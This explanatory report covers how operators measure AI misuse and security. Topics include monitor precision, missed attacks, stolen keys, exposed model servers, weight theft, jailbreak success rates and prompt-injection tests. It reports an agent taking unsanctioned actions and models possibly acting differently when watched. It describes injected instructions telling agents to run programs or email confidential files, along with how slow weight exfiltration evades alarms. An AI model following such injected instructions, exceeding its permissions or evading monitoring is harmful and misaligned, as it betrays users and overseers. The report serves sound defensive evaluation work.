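The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare an event is when interpreting a test for it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through the consequences for conventional computer security, using a hypothetical small office whose machines write a million log records a day, including ten from each of two attempted intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.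 If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector. His intrusion figures were assumptions, because real ones were hard to get, and his warning that staff would learn to ignore every alarm was a judgement that he didn't test. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on his particular office. It gives the same advice for Wren:

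| Change to the monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every hostile request | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| A second check keeps 95% of real alerts and 2% of false ones | 86 | 200 | 30% |

Perfect detection barely changes the precision. A second, slower check on the flagged requests raises it far more, but loses four or five real alerts. Because this check only processes about 10,000 requests, it can cost much more per request than the first. The 2% is optimistic if both checks wrongly flag the same harmless requests, such as questions from a vaccine laboratory.

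A larger unit of count can help as well. If the 100 hostile requests come from 50 of Wren's 500,000 accounts, and the monitor judges each account's whole day with the same two error rates, it produces 45 real alerts and 500 false ones, for a precision of about 8%. (Decoy servers largely escape the problem, because legitimate users have no reason to contact them.)

Of the requests that Wren's monitor doesn't flag, 99.9999% are harmless, but like overall accuracy, this figure is high mainly because attacks are rare. The operator still has to estimate how many attacks got through.

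### Planting test events

One way is to insert harmless imitations of an attack into live traffic and see how many the monitoring finds. Suppose Wren's testers imitate 200 key thefts in a month. In each, the key of a test account suddenly begins to send bulk requests from an unfamiliar network. The monitoring finds 150 of them, or 75%. In the same month it finds 600 real thefts, which analysts have confirmed. If it finds real thefts as often as imitations, those 600 are three quarters of the total:

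estimated total = 600 ÷ 0.75 = 800

About 200 thefts therefore went unnoticed. The 75% detection rate is partly luck, since another 200 imitations might have produced 145 detections or 158. A 95% interval allows for this by giving a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 uses. The interval for the detection rate is about 69% to 80%, which gives roughly 745 to 875 real thefts. If the testers had planted only 20 imitations and the monitoring had found 15, the range would have been about 675 to 1,130 thefts.

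The interval doesn't account for the bigger danger that imitation thefts are easier to find than real ones. Testers tend to imitate attacks they know about, and the operator has probably built its monitoring around the same attacks. If the monitoring finds only 40% of real thefts, it missed 900 and the true total was 1,500, but the estimate would still be 800, with the same narrow range.

It helps to plant several kinds of event and report the detection rate for each. Suppose the 200 imitations consisted of 100 copies of familiar thefts, of which the monitoring found 95, and 100 new designs, of which it found 55. If the 600 real detections were also half familiar and half new, the estimated total would be 300 ÷ 0.95 + 300 ÷ 0.55, or about 861. Using the combined detection rate of 75% gives only 800, because it assumes that half of all real thefts were new designs, while the separate rates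 imply about 63%.

Testers should also keep the test hidden from both analysts and software. Analysts who know that a test is running will look harder, and software may recognise test accounts by a trivial feature such as the company's own network address. The testers should keep a sealed list of the imitation attacks they planted, so that they can score the result and exclude the imitations from the month's count of real attacks. Rao and colleagues report concerns that an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored, so a planted opportunity for an agent to misbehave may not reveal how it would behave unmonitored.

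### Comparing two detectors

Operators can also estimate the number of missed events without planting anything, if they have two separate ways of finding the same kind of event. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose Wren's automated monitor finds 120 accounts in a week that are collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model. A fraud team that works from payment records finds 100 such accounts. Sixty accounts are on both lists. The fraud team therefore found half of the monitor's 120 accounts. If it also found half of all such accounts, then its 100 are half of the total:

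estimated total = 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200

The two lists contain 160 different accounts, so about 40 escaped both. Luck alone would put the total between roughly 180 and 220.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an account's chance of being on the other. In practice, both detectors tend to catch the same careless attackers and miss the same careful ones. Suppose another 150 accounts send their requests slowly and pay with stolen cards that look normal. If neither detector finds any of them, the estimate stays at 200, although the true total is 350. Detectors that share a weakness usually produce an estimate that is too low, so it is often safest to read the result as "probably at least 200". This problem would be particularly bad with two filters built from similar language models.

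The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor watched mainly API customers and the fraud team mainly chat customers, the overlap might be only 10 accounts, and the formula would give 1,200. Mistakes in the lists can also raise the estimate. If 20 of the monitor's 120 accounts were innocent and so missing from the fraud team's list, the correct calculation would be 100 × 100 ÷ 60, or about 167. Staff have to remove false positives before comparing the lists, match accounts by the same rule on both, and stop the two teams from passing each other tips during the week.

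### Reviewing traffic that nothing flagged

The most direct method is to read a random sample of unflagged requests, which doesn't require imitations or a second detector. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of a day's roughly 10 million unflagged requests and find two that broke Wren's rules. That is 0.02%, which implies about 2,000 missed violations that day.

The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 240 to 7,200. If the reviewers had drawn one more violation, the estimate would have been 3,000. Even a sample of 10,000 with no violations would be compatible with about 3,000 in the day's traffic. Reviewers' mistakes also have a large effect at such low rates, since a single harmless request misjudged as a violation would account for half of the estimate.

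This method is impractical for the rarest attacks. The biological-weapons monitor missed 10 requests in 10 million, so reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged requests to find one, on average.

Reviewers can find more violations for the same amount of reading if they use the filter's scores to choose which requests to read. Suppose they read 5,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million. They find 50 violations in the first sample and none in the second. This implies about 1,000 violations among the high-scoring requests, but there could still be up to about 6,000 among the rest, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in the group where they found nothing. The reviewers must scale up each sample separately. Pooling them would give 50 violations in 10,000 requests, or 50,000 in the day's traffic, which is far too high.

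A reviewer who reads one request at a time will also miss attacks that are visible only across many requests, so sampling for those attacks should be by session or account. This requires reading more of each customer's conversations, and restrictions on access limit how far the method can be used in practice. Anthropic, for example, allows staff to read the conversations it retains for its covered models only through a controlled route, such as when an automated system has flagged the content. An operator that permits reading only after a flag protects its customers' privacy but can't review unflagged traffic.

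The operator can't review requests from customers with zero retention. If those customers send 3 million of Wren's 10 million requests, two violations in a sample of 10,000 from the other 7 million imply about 1,400 violations in that group. The operator can't assume the same rate for the 3 million, because an attacker who knows that nobody can read those requests has a reason to use a zero-retention account.

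## Measuring unauthorised access

Someone using a stolen key may send the same kind of request as the key's owner, so the text of a request rarely shows whether the access was unauthorised. To count unauthorised access, an operator has to work out who sent each request and whether that person had permission. Strangers try passwords and keys often enough for an operator to count the attempts, but thefts of a model's stored weights are so rare that the operator mostly has to test the protection instead.

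### Accounts and API keys

| Measure | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Failed log-ins per 1,000 | Failed log-ins ÷ all log-in attempts × 1,000 | Log-in records |
| Unauthorised log-ins per 1,000 | Successful log-ins by strangers ÷ all successful log-ins × 1,000 | Log-in records, customers' reports and investigations |
| Leaked keys found | Number of different working keys found in public places in a month | Scans of public code and of stolen data, checked against the operator's list of keys |
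| Median time to revoke | Middle value of the time from leak to revocation, including keys that still work | Scan results and the record of revoked keys |

Failed log-ins mostly reflect typing mistakes and automated guessing, so an operator that watches only failures can badly overestimate the damage from an attack. Suppose people try to log in to Wren a million times in a week and fail 30,000 times, or 30 per 1,000 attempts. Investigators confirm that strangers made 200 of the 970,000 successful log-ins, or 0.21 per 1,000. The next week is the same, except that somebody also runs a script that tries 500,000 passwords from an old leak, and 50 of them work. The failure rate rises to 353 per 1,000, nearly twelve times as high, while the rate of unauthorised log-ins rises by only a quarter, to 0.26 per 1,000.

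It would also miss thieves who already have a working key, because they don't fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes two such cases. A hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties and media entirely through stolen API keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves got the keys from Anthropic's customers, so a count of intrusions into Anthropic's own systems would have missed both cases. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common key theft is or how long it usually lasts.

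Scans of public code give a better idea of the number of leaks. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding passwords and keys in code, searches public commits (saved changes to a program) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% on the year before. It also reports that the number of public commits grew by about 43% to 1.94 billion, so leaked AI secrets per million commits rose 27%, from about 520 to about 660. For secrets of all kinds, the total rose by 34% but the rate per commit fell by about 6%.

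More programs now use AI services, so even the 27% doesn't mean that programmers have become more careless with AI keys. To measure carelessness, one would divide the number of leaked keys by the number in use, which only the providers know. The scan also misses private code. Internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain such secrets, according to a summary of GitGuardian's findings on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

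The same summary reports that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026. Since more than half still worked after at least three years, the median time to revoke must be longer than three years. The figure covers secrets for every kind of service, so it could be different for AI keys alone.

Leaving out keys that nobody has revoked can make the median much shorter. Suppose Wren's staff find nine leaked keys and revoke five of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours. The other four still work after more than a day. The median is three hours for the revoked keys but eight hours for all nine. If staff had revoked only four, the correct entry would be "more than a day", because the middle key would still be working.

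Thieves also take session tokens, strings that a browser stores to keep a user logged in. A thief who copies one can often enter the account without a password. Okta, which sells log-in protection, examined a collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines, which criminals had posted for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta found 561 Anthropic tokens, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 working API keys for four AI services.

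Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines but give access to all of Google's services, including those unrelated to AI. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 machines, or about 7%. Some unexpired tokens may also have been useless because the provider had cancelled them. The data was a free sample, which criminals release to advertise their paid collections, so there is no particular reason to think it was typical.

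Neither company's count shows how many of the secrets a thief used. An operator can find this out for its own keys by checking its log for unfamiliar use of each leaked key that occurred before the key was revoked. The share of known leaked keys with such use is probably a more useful measure than the number of leaks alone.

### Self-hosted model servers

Many organisations download a model and run it on their own machines, often with free software such as Ollama. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default. It also accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but administrators often change that setting, and then anyone on the internet may be able to use the model. Each address at which a server accepts requests is an endpoint. The basic measure is:

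share exposed = endpoints that answer an outsider without valid credentials ÷ all model endpoints the organisation runs

The numerator comes from a scan the organisation runs from outside its network, and the denominator comes from its inventory. Suppose a company's inventory lists 40 endpoints and three of them, or 7.5%, respond to the scan. Two servers that a research team set up without telling anyone also respond. The inventory is therefore incomplete, and the share of endpoints that respond is at least 5 of 42, or 12%.

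Security companies run similar scans across the whole internet, with very different results. Cisco (2025) reported about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, of which roughly a fifth were actively serving models. SentinelOne and Censys (2026) reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. Cisco briefly searched a search engine for connected devices, while SentinelOne and Censys counted every distinct host they saw over 293 days, so a home server whose internet address changes every week could be counted dozens of times. They also found that a core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity, which is probably a better guide to how many are open at once. All three companies sell security products or scanning data. Their scans can show that a server responds, but not whether a stranger has misused it or whether it is a decoy.

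Decoy servers record what strangers do when they find an open model. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. These sessions probed more than 73 model endpoints, apparently to find badly configured servers that would give free access to commercial models. GreyNoise attributes them to one professional attacker. It thinks a separate campaign, from 62 addresses, was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

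Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, ran decoys for four kinds of AI software from February to June 2026. The ranking of the probes depends on the unit:

| Type of probe | Requests | Source addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the server working? | about 60,000 | 235 | about 255 |
| Which models does it list? | about 31,000 | about 1,000 | about 31 |
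| Asking the model what it is | 446 | 57 | about 8 |

Probes checking whether a server works accounted for the most requests, but about four times as many addresses requested the list of models. One address sent about 23,000 requests while trying 40 different key values.

Zenity Labs concluded that the activity pointed to a broader malicious campaign, partly because other services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. These flags are fairly weak evidence of intent, because heavy scanning alone can get an address flagged. Zenity Labs also acknowledges that none of the probes was a complete attack.

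Decoys don't measure how many real servers strangers have broken into, and they miss attackers who recognise a decoy or already have a target. Their raw totals also depend on how many decoys a company runs. The number of different sources per decoy per day would be comparable between companies, but neither company's post gives the number of decoys.

### Breaches that organisations report

Scans find openings and decoys record attempts, while the best-known figures for actual breaches come from the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute carries out the research, and IBM sponsors it, analyses the results and sells the kind of security products that the findings favour. The latest edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). More than 20% of them had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes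 were in the surrounding systems, namely compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

All 602 organisations had suffered some kind of breach, so the survey can't show how likely a breach is. This is easy to miss. IBM (2025) announced the previous edition with the headline that 13% of organisations had reported breaches of AI models or applications, but the 13% was a share of breached organisations.

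The survey can't establish whether the rise from 13% to 21% is real. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that the researchers chose organisations by judgement and drew a different sample each year, so margins of error don't apply. It adds that they relied on what people said about their own employers, and didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

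Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). That number means little without the equivalent for everyone else. IBM provides something close to it, since only 40% of all organisations in the survey used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, the comparison would look roughly like this:

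| | Organisations | With an AI-related breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Without access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |

This would be a large difference if the two questions had been the same, but they weren't. People who have just had a breach are also more likely to decide that their controls were not "proper", and organisations with access controls probably do other things well too. The survey is consistent with access controls helping, but it doesn't show by how much.

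### Models released only to selected users

A developer may limit a powerful model to a few approved organisations. The developer can then compare everyone who uses the model with a list of people who are allowed to:

unapproved share = users who aren't on the approved list ÷ all users of the model

The data comes from the developer's access log, the partners' logs and the approved list. A log usually identifies a credential, not a person, so it can miss unauthorised users. Suppose 400 approved people have access to a restricted version of Wren, and one of them shares a password with five friends. The log still shows only approved users, so the measured unapproved share is zero.

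The main 2026 case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April for selected organisations to use in defensive security work. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model since the day it was announced, and had shown Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access.

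A careful record would list this event as "reported, with evidence" until the developer confirms or refutes it. In a statement carried by The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, but not that the access took place. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that there was no indication of access beyond the contractor's environment, although Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased models. If Bloomberg's account is right, the access lasted at least 14 days.

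In a case that Anthropic confirmed, a Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI supplier, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, none of those attempts to reach the model worked.

In both cases the attackers went through, or tried to go through, another company that worked with the developer. It is therefore useful to know how much of the access goes through suppliers and how much of that the developer can see:

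supplier coverage = supplier environments whose logs the developer receives ÷ all supplier environments with access

The developer can take both numbers from its contracts and its log system. It can also run tests, for instance by giving testers unapproved accounts and counting how many routes give them access. If 3 of 20 routes do, the developer has three faults to repair, however many real intruders there are. Finally, the developer can use its incident records to calculate the share of confirmed cases that an outsider found first. If journalists or customers discover most of them, the developer's own monitoring isn't working well.

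### Stored weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer's log-ins, filters and bans don't apply. Since there may be no thefts to count, the usual measures are how many people and programs could take the weights and how quickly they could copy them out.

| Measure | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can read the weights | Staff with direct or indirect read access ÷ all staff | Permission lists for storage and for the programs that load the weights |
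| Services that can read the weights | Services with read permission ÷ all services | Permission lists for service accounts |
| Unexplained outbound data | (Data leaving the network − data that approved activity accounts for) ÷ size of the weights | Network meters and request logs |

Staff who don't have permission to open a model's weights may still have indirect access through a service, which is a program that runs under its own account, such as the one that loads the model to answer customers. Suppose Wren's operator has 400 staff, and 12 of them (3%) have permission to open the file of weights. Another 45 engineers can change the code of a service that loads the file, so any of them could make the service copy it somewhere else. The share of staff with direct or indirect access is therefore 57 of 400, or about 14%.

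Outbound data is a useful measure because model weights are large. If Wren's model has 500 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 1,000 gigabytes. Wren's answers to customers come to perhaps 30 gigabytes a day. Suppose the request log accounts for those 30 gigabytes, but the network meter shows 40 leaving on a normal day. The unexplained 10 gigabytes equal 1% of the weights, so a thief taking that much each day would have the whole file in 100 days. An alarm that goes off only when 10% of the weights leave in one day would miss this, so the operator should also add up the unexplained data over several months.

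A thief might first shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. This could reduce it to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the theft would then take 25 days. Some of the unexplained data will also have innocent causes, such as unrecorded backups, and network meters can't detect someone carrying out a disk. Even so, a cap on outbound data slows theft over the network, which gives the operator more time to notice. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

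### Judging weight security against a class of attacker

An operator can't infer much from never having detected a theft. Even if it were certain to notice every theft, five years without one would be compatible with a rate of about 0.6 thefts a year. It is also least likely to notice the most capable thieves.

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) proposed a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the policy research organisation RAND. They define five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably withstand:

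| Level | Attackers the system could probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Each security level (SL) describes a class of attacker by its people, time and money. The attackers at SL3 are comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Those at SL5 are closer to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. This detail makes a security claim much easier to test, because an expert can at least argue about whether ten professionals with $1 million could steal the weights, but can't assess a claim like "our weights are secure".

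To judge a system, assessors go through the possible routes to the weights and ask whether the named attacker could complete each one. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 types of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. A system is only as secure as its easiest route, so having 95% of the protections recommended for SL3 doesn't put an operator 95% of the way to SL3. The missing 5% might include the only one that stops an insider from copying the weights.

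The operator can also hire a team with roughly the same resources as the named attacker and ask it to steal a dummy file. If the team succeeds, the system doesn't meet the claim. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that it does meet the claim. If three teams try independently and all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. For SL4 and SL5, hardly any operator could afford a realistic test, so the judgement depends mostly on experts' reasoning. The assessors should report the class of attacker, the routes they examined and the tests they ran, not just "SL3".

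### Unauthorised access by an agent

An operator's own agent may also do things it has no permission to do, and the figure again depends on what is counted. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, or about 16 actions per 100 runs, and a reader who mistook the second figure for a share of runs would think the problem twice as common. The share of runs is the better measure of how often an agent oversteps its permissions, because several actions in one run may have the same cause. With only 122 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. An operator that publishes such a count should also state how many of the actions reached a system or file that was off limits, since an agent can break other rules without gaining unauthorised access.

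## Measuring how often safeguards are bypassed

A customer with a valid key and every permission can still get a model to do something its operator forbids. The usual measure of how often this happens is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals that a judge decides testers achieved within a stated number of tries. The same system can have very different attack success rates depending on how testers set up the test.

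### What the rate counts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain which choices determine what an attack success rate means. In plain terms, testers have to settle five things:

1. The attack goals, such as obtaining working malware or a phishing page. A test uses a sample of goals, so testers should state what larger set the sample represents.
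2. The conditions, meaning what the attackers know and what they may do. They might develop their attacks on the model under test, for example, or on a different one.
3. The number of tries at each goal.
4. The judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a try succeeded.
5. The aggregation, which is the rule for turning the results of single tries into one percentage.

As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it sounds like a share of attacks, but the figure is a share of goals. Suppose the testers of Wren, the fictional assistant, have 100 goals and 50 published jailbreaks, and try each jailbreak once on each goal. Of the 5,000 tries, 60 succeed, and together they achieve 12 of the goals. The best single jailbreak achieves seven.

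| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a single try succeed? | 60 ÷ 5,000 | 1.2% |
| How many goals does the best jailbreak achieve? | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| How many goals does at least one of the 50 jailbreaks achieve? | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |

Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as attack success rates. The label "Top-1" is also ambiguous, because some studies use it for the best single jailbreak and others for at least one success per goal.

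The goals can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be fine in two. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. If the judge counts an answer to a harmless question as a bypass, the rate makes the model look less safe than it is.

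Similarly, a higher bypass rate for hate speech than for malware doesn't show that a model is weaker on hate speech, because the testers may have written easier hate-speech requests.

### Why more tries give a higher rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may work the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

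chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, an attacker who has 392 tries succeeds 98% of the time.

The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The original researchers reported success rates on Llama 2 of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one called GCG. GCG adds a string of odd characters to a request and improves the string over 500 steps. The researchers took one answer using the final string. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's randomness. The researchers collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge.

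GCG had one try at each goal and the other method had 392, so the figures don't show which is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using strings from its intermediate steps. Both figures are for Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so they don't describe a current model, but testers can make the same mistake with any model.

Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests, unmodified, 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, with the randomness of its output set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer succeeded. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who reports a new jailbreak's success rate over many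 tries should also report the rate for the plain request over the same number of tries.

### Why an average can't be scaled up

The formula works for a single goal. Putting the average success rate of all goals into it can give an answer that is far too high. In each column of the table below, 1% of single tries succeed.

| Tries per goal | Every goal has p = 1% | 10% of goals have p = 10%, the rest have zero |
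|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, an attacker has achieved nearly everything achievable by the hundredth try, and further tries add almost nothing.

Real systems tend to fall between the two columns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems. Strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is close, but 99% for 100.

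A one-try average can also hide a change for the worse. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more random, the attack's one-try success rate stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings. The success rate for 49 tries rose, because many goals went from practically impossible to unlikely. An operator who tracked only the one-try rate would have missed this increased risk from persistent attackers.

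The same ambiguity affects published refusal rates. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of 61 forbidden coding requests, such as requests for malware. Testers ran each request ten times without the extra safeguards that customers would face. Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of runs, so it failed to refuse in about 59 of 610. If those failures came from six requests that almost always get through, someone with ten tries at each request could get help with 10% of them. If they came from 59 requests that each got through once, the same person could get help with 97%.

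Evaluators can estimate how often at least one of ten tries succeeds by making many more tries at each goal and recording every result. For example, if five of 200 tries at one goal succeed, ten tries drawn at random from those 200 have about a 23% chance of including a success. Calculating this chance for each goal and then averaging gives the ten-try rate. This only works if the log contains every try. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

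### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Testers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so they often use another model as the judge. Like a filter, the judge has a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR), but here a "positive" is a try that it counts as a success. With one try per goal, the rate that testers can expect to observe is:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

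Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If Wren's testers observe a rate of 12%, and their judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. In a test of 1,000 goals, that is about 82 real successes. The judge correctly counts 74 of them and wrongly counts 46 failures as successes, for a total of 120.

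To find the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of answers by hand, and the accuracy of the correction depends on that sample. If the 5% came from 10 mistakes in 200 failed attempts, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4% to 9%. The corrected rate could then be from about 4% to 11%, even before allowing for other sources of error. The formula can also give a negative number when the observed rate is very low. This may happen by chance, or because the testers measured the judge's errors on answers unlike the ones in the test.

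False positives build up when testers make many tries at each goal. Suppose a model refuses every request, and a judge mistakes 5% of refusals for successes. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it would report at least one success for about 92% of goals after 50 tries at each. The correction above doesn't apply to the share of goals with at least one success. Having a person check the reported successes for each goal until they find a real one is usually simpler.

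A judge can also be more accurate on one model than on another, which makes comparisons unreliable. Comparisons can be misleading even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of the successful attacks on the first system and counts more of the failed attacks on the second as successes.

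They also cite a real case, involving one jailbreak and two older Claude models:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Whether Sonnet or Haiku looks worse depends on which of the two judges is used. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method. Readers could then at least see when a ranking depends on the judge.

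### Small numbers and results of zero

Even with a perfect judge, a test's result is uncertain because it covers a limited number of tries. In Wren's example report, 9 of 400 sessions succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 4.2% for the success rate, but only if the sessions are independent. If all nine successes came from the same goal, the test would mainly show that the safeguards are weak for 1 of the 40 goals tested. The 95% interval for the share of such goals would be about 0.1% to 13%.

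A result of zero also has an upper limit. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher true rate would make a run of 300 failures less likely still. So after 300 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. There is a convenient shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

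| Independent trials, all failures | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

An operator that wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single success.

Ten tries at each of 30 goals don't count as 300 independent trials, because tries at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. It is safer to count the 30 goals and report a limit of 10%. A judge that detects only half of real successes doubles that limit. The limit applies only to the kind of attack tested, such as published jailbreaks, not to attacks that someone adapts to the defence.

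### Agents that follow hidden instructions

With an agent, testers also have to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find and set up a popular project. The project's README file contains a line telling any AI system to download and run a program. A tester could record a success when the assistant reads the line, when it tries to run the program, when the program runs, or when the program does damage.

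The invented results below show how much this choice can matter. Wren's testers run its agent through 200 scenarios, each with a hidden instruction to email a confidential file to a stranger.

| Stage | Scenarios | Share of scenarios in which the agent read the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the instruction | 180 | 100% |
| It tries to carry the instruction out | 36 | 20% |
| An email leaves | 12 | 6.7% |
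| The email contains the confidential file | 5 | 2.8% |

The denominator is 180 because the agent never opened the page in the other 20 scenarios, so those scenarios didn't test its resistance. A separate check on the agent's actions stopped 24 of the 36 attempts, and in seven more the agent sent an email without the attachment.

The 20% measures the model, while the 6.7% also includes the effect of the check. The operator should publish every row. If it published only the 2.8%, readers wouldn't learn that the model obeys one hidden instruction in five, or that a missing attachment sometimes protected customers. If it published only the 20%, they wouldn't see how much the check helps.

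Testers can also report an average, which reflects how much an agent does after a single bad decision:

unsafe actions per scenario = unsafe actions that went through ÷ scenarios in which the agent read the instruction

If the agent carried out 27 unsafe actions in those 12 scenarios, the average is 27 ÷ 180, or 0.15.

Dehghantanha proposes several measures that testers can calculate from a record of an agent's steps, including an Unsafe Action Rate and a Policy Adherence Rate. The survey also distinguishes outcomes (leaked data, fraud and wasted resources) from enablers (extra privileges or a lasting foothold), which make later attacks easier. This distinction helps testers decide what counts as harm. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, a test that counts only leaks would record the attack as a failure, even though the agent might leak something later.

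Measuring an agent's safeguards also involves checking how often it still does its job. Anthropic pairs its 61 forbidden coding requests with 61 tasks that are sensitive but allowed, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of runs of the allowed tasks.

### Prompt-injection rates in 2026 system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in documents called system cards. Anthropic's 2026 cards report prompt-injection results in enough detail to show how much those results depend on the test conditions.

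One set of results comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from public competitions in which people try to hijack agents from several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in Britain and the United States, describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan selected attacks from the entries that worked well across different models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within the given number of tries.

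| Model | System card | 1 try | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
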